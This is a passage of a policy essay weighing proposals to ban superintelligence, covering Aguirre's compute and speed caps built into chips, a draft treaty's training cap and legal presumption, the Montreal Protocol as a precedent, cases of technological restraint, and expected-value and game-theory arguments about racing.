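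*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues against combining three properties in one AI system. Autonomy is the ability to act without supervision, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence is competence at mental tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, has intelligence without the other two. A chatbot is general but mostly waits for instructions. Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts, and superintelligence as anything beyond that. He would let companies build "Tool AI" that does not combine all three.

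This definition describes the danger better than a single scale does, and it shows developers what they may still build. But each of the three properties is itself a matter of degree, so lawmakers would have to draw three lines instead of one. Autonomy is also easy to add later. A programmer can connect a passive model to tools and to software that feeds its answers back to it as new instructions, without training the model further.

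Aguirre therefore wants enforcement to rely on two caps rather than on the definition. One is a hard cap on the computation used to train a system, and the other limits how fast it may run. The speed cap is there because a finished model can do better if it computes for longer, which a training cap does not address. He roughly estimates that 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second are enough for a model to keep up with a person reading and writing. OpenAI's o3 used about 10²⁰ a second, at least ten thousand times as many, to match the speed of people solving a set of hard puzzles.

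He would build the caps into the chips. A chip could require a licence that covered a fixed number of operations, and the licensing body could stop a model by not renewing the licence. A chip could also refuse to connect to chips not on an approved list. He admits that progress in hardware and algorithms could undermine his caps, as it could the limits in the treaty drafts.

Aguirre also cites precedents, writing that governments have set limits on nuclear technology, weapons of mass destruction, weapons in space, environmentally destructive processes, the bioengineering of humans, and eugenics. In a note he adds that armies have not produced cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, although they probably could. The example is weak because an army would have to wait about eighteen years for a cloned recruit and nobody knows which genes to change. But he concludes cautiously that the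 armies chose not to do it, and that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". So he thinks China and the United States must each decide for themselves not to build superintelligence, and that a treaty would then assure each that the other was keeping to its decision.

### Two models under each rule

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, shows how differently these rules work. DeepSeek built it by further training an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Training V3 alone took about three times the treaty draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so R1 is over the cap too. The second model in the table is hypothetical, and its developer has found much better algorithms and uses only 9×10²³ FLOP, just below the cap.

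| Rule | DeepSeek-R1 | More efficient future model |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks | Legal | Illegal if it does, which testers would learn after training |
| Could destroy humanity | Legal | Illegal if it could, but nobody can test this safely |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal to train | Legal to train |
| Precursors such as automated AI research | Arguable | Illegal if it can do the research by itself |
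| High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Legal, with regulation | Illegal if it has all three |

Whether the precursor rule covers R1 is debatable. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train six smaller models, so in a literal sense an AI was improving AIs. But people designed and ran the process, and few would call it automated research.

The cap is the only rule in the table that gives a definite answer for both models, but both answers may be wrong. It would ban R1, which did no great harm that would justify a ban. The drafters accept this in order to keep a safety margin, but better algorithms could erase that margin. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, then after four years the future model's legal run of 9×10²³ FLOP would achieve as much as a run of about 7×10²⁵ FLOP today. That is more than twenty times what V3 used and, by Aguirre's figures, within the range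 of the leading models of early 2025. A few more years of such progress would take a legal model well beyond them.

### A presumption in place of a definition

The draft treaty links the cap to the ban through a legal presumption that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Courts in some countries similarly presume that anyone caught with more than a certain weight of drugs meant to sell them, so the prosecutor has to prove only the weight. An accuser under the treaty would have to prove only the number of operations used in training.

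This would stop a company from escaping the limit by saying that it was building a better search engine, and inspectors would not need to agree on what intelligence is. In many countries an accused drug dealer may try to show that the drugs were for personal use, but the draft treaty gives AI developers no such defence after the fact. They would need permission in advance for larger runs, which two thirds of the treaty's Executive Council could grant for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

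Laws often replace a vague idea with a number, such as a voting age for maturity or a blood alcohol limit for fitness to drive. These measures are crude, but people accept them because the number stays roughly right for years and mistakes near the line do limited harm. A limit on computation has neither advantage, because better algorithms soon make it too high, and one mistake could be fatal if the drafters are right about the danger.

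The presumption therefore leaves the problem of definition to the people who set the limits. Every year or so, they would have to judge how much computation is too close to superintelligence, and to do that they would need some idea of what a superintelligence is and how near it might be. Even below the cap, the treaty's agency could pause a run it was monitoring if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the draft does not define "worrisome". This discretion is probably necessary, because no fixed list could cover abilities that nobody has seen yet. But governments would have to trust the agency's judgement on the question they could not settle in the text.

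The presumption would not apply to the more efficient model in the table, because its developer would have reported the run and stayed within the limits. The treaty would still forbid the model if it were a superintelligence, but an accuser could not rely on a count of operations and would have to show that the model could destroy humanity.

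## The Montreal Protocol and the objection from economic value

Many people who doubt that governments will ban superintelligence argue that the earlier bans required countries to give up little of value. Almost nobody wanted to clone a child, and most generals had better weapons than biological ones. AI is already a large industry, and governments expect it to matter in war. If the objection is right, the precedents show only that countries will ban things they have little use for.

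The writer in Mindplex argues that investors want financial returns, armed forces want superiority, and no Western leader will risk falling behind, so a ban is like asking oil companies to stop drilling during an energy crisis. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. The commenter therefore expects politicians to find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than on nuclear power.

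The best answer would be a case where countries gave up a profitable product. Scher cites one, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But he concedes that the market for those chemicals was much smaller than the market for AI.

### How much money is at stake

The most reliable figures on AI come from company accounts. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, including $89 billion from data centres, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $385 billion.

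The investment figures include planned spending. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77 per cent more than the year before on data centres and other long-lasting assets. Some of this spending, such as that on Amazon's warehouses, is unrelated to AI, and much of the rest goes to Nvidia, so the two totals overlap.

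The latest revenue figures for the leading developers come from leaks. In late September, unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, usually a recent month's subscription income multiplied by twelve, was near $70 billion. Press reports in mid-August had put it at just over $40 billion, so either sales were growing extremely fast or one of the figures is unreliable. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

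Scher estimates that the market for ozone-destroying chemicals was worth about $10 billion around 1987, and compares this with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. These figures measure different things, since the first is a year's sales and the second is the price of a whole company. Adjusted for inflation, $10 billion in 1987 would be nearly $30 billion now, and Nvidia's yearly sales are about thirteen times that. His estimate for the chemicals may also be too high. Factories made roughly a million tonnes of them a year and sold them for a dollar or two a kilogram, so sales were probably closer to $2 billion.

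However, the chemicals were worth more to the economy than their price suggests. American industry estimated that about $28 billion a year in goods and services depended on them in the United States alone. Governments did give up something valuable in 1987, though nothing on the scale of AI.

### How the world gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded foam and cleaned electronic circuits. They were cheap, did not burn and were not very poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

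Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Under the first version, rich countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. As the evidence grew, the members changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000, then brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had resisted regulation for a decade. It had largely dropped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, because they would cost more and no law required anyone to buy them. In 1986 it announced its support for international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, and the company could expect to sell the replacements.

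Companies therefore still had to develop the substitutes, and the prospect of regulation made this worthwhile. Some users found they needed no replacement chemical. Electronics manufacturers, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to solder them in ways that left nothing to clean.

The treaty was also a good bargain for the United States, which led the negotiations. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion by 2075 and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the same estimates, the United States would have gained more than a trillion dollars even if it had acted alone.

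Countries outside the agreement might still have taken over the CFC business. To prevent this, members agreed to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electronics, joined in 1992, partly to avoid these restrictions.

China and India objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage and now wanted poor ones to pay for more expensive refrigerators. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, and both countries joined within two years. The fund has since spent well over $4 billion.

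Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol, and they have ended almost 99 per cent of their use of the chemicals it controls. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used in foam, had been rising for several years. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell again.

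### What an AI treaty could copy

The trade measures have the closest counterpart in AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022, and the draft treaties would let only members own large numbers of them. Such measures work when the members control most of the supply or demand. They would put heavy pressure on a medium-sized country, but much less on China, which is building its own chip industry, or on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

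AI also has few important producers, as the CFC industry did. But DuPont could lose its CFC business with little harm, while data centres brought Nvidia about 93 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to July. OpenAI and Anthropic have even less other business to rely on. A ban would take away the future products that all three have planned around, so none of them has DuPont's reasons to change sides.

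The Montreal fund would be harder to copy. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This might attract countries with no leading AI companies, much as the fund attracted countries that wanted affordable refrigerators. It offers little to the countries that lead in AI, which already have that infrastructure. The fund's total spending over more than thirty years would cover about two days of the four technology companies' planned investment in 2026.

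Two of the protocol's advantages have no counterpart in AI. First, anyone with a suitable instrument can measure CFCs in the air, even downwind of a country that refuses inspectors, but secret training leaves no such trace. Second, the damage from CFCs grew with the amount released, so halving production was useful from the start, and several years of cheating in China did not undo the treaty.

### The search for other valuable technologies

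Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases beyond the Montreal Protocol. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that she guesses were valuable but that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons. One is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

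Grace also doubts that economic forces are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin is good evidence that people can neglect something valuable for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because investors are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

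Her colleagues then looked for stronger evidence. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The project excludes technologies that people dropped because they did not work or would have hurt mainly their owners. The group lists CFCs as a plausible case but has not investigated them.

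Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied three cases in detail, including solar geoengineering, in which aircraft would spread particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. No country has done it, and opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments.

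Another case is nuclear power, which Italy banned and which American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build. The last is challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from not using them at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

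These sums are comparable to the value of the AI industry, but nobody could have collected most of them. A country that cooled the planet would have shared the benefit with everyone else, and Pfizer would not have earned a trillion dollars by selling its vaccine a month earlier. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Companies such as Anthropic can charge customers for AI, and AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

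The cases suggest how people came to resist. People would see an oil company that secretly dimmed the sun to protect its business as a villain, and regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Campaigners could try to create similar attitudes towards AI. But AI Impacts warns that scientists can more easily make a subject taboo before many people have built careers on it, and that the success achieved with nuclear power might not be enough if a single AI system could endanger the whole world.

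The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has searched more widely. He said on an online forum that his survey had about 160 candidate cases, but that many needed much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his account of the project, includes Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered.

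Some of these cases are poor evidence of restraint. Smaller bombs could have served almost every military use of Teller's bomb. Maas also attributes the decline of the first electric cars partly to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but a simpler explanation is that the batteries of the time gave a short range and took hours to charge. The abandoned nuclear programmes are much better evidence, though allies or outside pressure influenced many of those decisions.

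Maas recognises that motives are hard to determine, but he thinks people tend to underestimate how often restraint has happened. If a government drops a promising weapon because of the risk, later writers may assume that the weapon could never have worked. He finds a few cases where treaties, public opinion or concern about danger made the difference. But he notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain reward and earned nothing during development. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model while they work on the next.

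### Keeping the AI that already exists

Advocates reply that a ban would sacrifice much less economic value than critics suppose. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using current AI systems. Aguirre adds that some of the most capable systems are narrow, such as those that recognise speech, predict scientific results or play games. They need relatively little computing power, and he thinks they could greatly speed up progress in other technologies without general AI.

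This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a ban would switch off every chatbot, but the drafts would stop much more than superintelligence. They cap new training at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download, about five times. A company could keep offering either model but could not lawfully train another on the same scale, except for a few approved purposes.

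The loss would be small at first but would grow as existing models became outdated, because developers could add only limited further training. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models at the cap more capable by the time an agreement begins. After that, the research restrictions they propose would slow or stop such improvements. They accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful abilities, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

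Investors would probably feel the loss immediately. In September Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, that valuation was about twenty times revenue. Such a price makes sense only if investors expect sales to grow enormously, and much of that growth depends on models that the drafts would forbid.

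In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the restriction of one research programme a "drop in the bucket" for governments and society. That is reasonable as a claim about state power, which was their subject, but it would be much harder to defend as an estimate of the cost. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith supports preparing to restrain AI, but expects limited tools to involve more sacrifice than plans like Aguirre's suggest. He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself.

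### When building is a bad bet

The advocates' stronger reply is that superintelligence has no value to give up if it would kill its owner. Grace compares it to a machine that sprays excrement in its user's eyes, which people could easily build but have no economic reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point by comparing the race to suicide.

The reply depends on how likely disaster is. Suppose building a superintelligence brings a gain G if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in disaster, and the probability of disaster is p. The expected value is (1 − p)G − pL. Building it is worthwhile only if this is above zero, so p must be below G/(G + L).

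Building is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 9 per cent if the loss is ten times the gain, or below about 1 per cent if the loss is a hundred times the gain. The calculation assumes that nobody else will build the machine if this builder holds back, and that the builder decides by expected value.

By this standard, even fairly modest fears justify stopping. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, those odds are still terrible, because the average result is a loss of about four times the gain. A 5 per cent risk is worth taking only if the loss is less than nineteen times the gain.

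Dean Ball and Max Tegmark could accept the same formula and the same loss and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, because their estimates of the risk differ so much. Ball's offhand estimate of 0.01 per cent is far below the limit of 1 per cent, and Tegmark's estimate of more than 90 per cent is far above it. Scher and colleagues write that many experts think the risk of extinction is around 10 per cent. At that risk, building would be justified only if the gain were more than a ninth of the loss.

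The answer also depends on whose losses the builder counts. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. Suppose the loss to humanity would be a hundred times the American gain, and an American government counted only the 4 per cent of the loss that fell on its own citizens. The loss it counted would be four times the gain, and the acceptable risk would rise from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. A company might count even less of the harm from a disaster that people survived, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay.

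If a safe superintelligence could cure diseases, delaying it would also harm people. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom, which considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom finds that they would generally gain from a delay of at most a few years once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This can hold even if the initial risk is 99 per cent, because the result depends on how quickly further research reduces that risk.

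A rough calculation shows how demanding this view is. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, so about 14 per cent would die during a twenty-year ban. Suppose a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, and the ban removed the danger completely. Counting only these lives, the ban would benefit people alive today only if the risk of building at once was above about 14 per cent.

Carlsmith thinks it is a serious moral mistake to leave out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct but very little from a delay. He instead compares how much AI risk falls with each year of delay to the yearly chance that another catastrophe will end civilisation, which he puts at about 0.1 per cent. On that basis, he thinks a delay of several years is probably worth it, and perhaps a much longer one. But he criticises advocates who would keep a ban in place until someone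 proves that AI is safe, however slowly the research is going.

### Why a sceptical government would still race

The formula so far leaves out the builder's rivals, but each government's choice depends partly on what it expects the others to do. Carlsmith imagines a country with one rival. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if the country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back.

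Suppose this country values a world it leads at 100, a shared world at 70, a world its rival leads at 40 and extinction at zero. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives the average value of each choice to this country, first with Carlsmith's risks and then for a government that thinks the risk is 1 per cent whatever anyone does.

| What the countries do | Value with Carlsmith's risks | Value if the risk is always 1 per cent |
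|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 63 | 69 |
| Only this country races | 50 | 99 |
| Only the rival races | 16 | 40 |
| Both race | 33 | 69 |

With Carlsmith's risks, the country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and race if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. An agreement can work well in such a game because each side wants to keep it as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Inspections would help create that trust.

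A government that puts the risk at 1 per cent should race no matter what its rival does. It also gains nothing from an agreement that both sides keep, because it values a world where both race at least as much as one where both hold back. It might still sign under pressure, or to slow its rival down. Its best result, 99, comes when it cheats and the rival keeps the agreement.

As more countries joined the Montreal Protocol, staying out became less attractive because outsiders had fewer places to sell their CFCs. With superintelligence, by contrast, a country that doubted the danger would have more to gain from racing once everyone else had stopped. To change its choice, the others would have to convince it that the danger was real, or use sanctions or the threat of attack to reduce its payoff from racing by at least 30 points on this scale.
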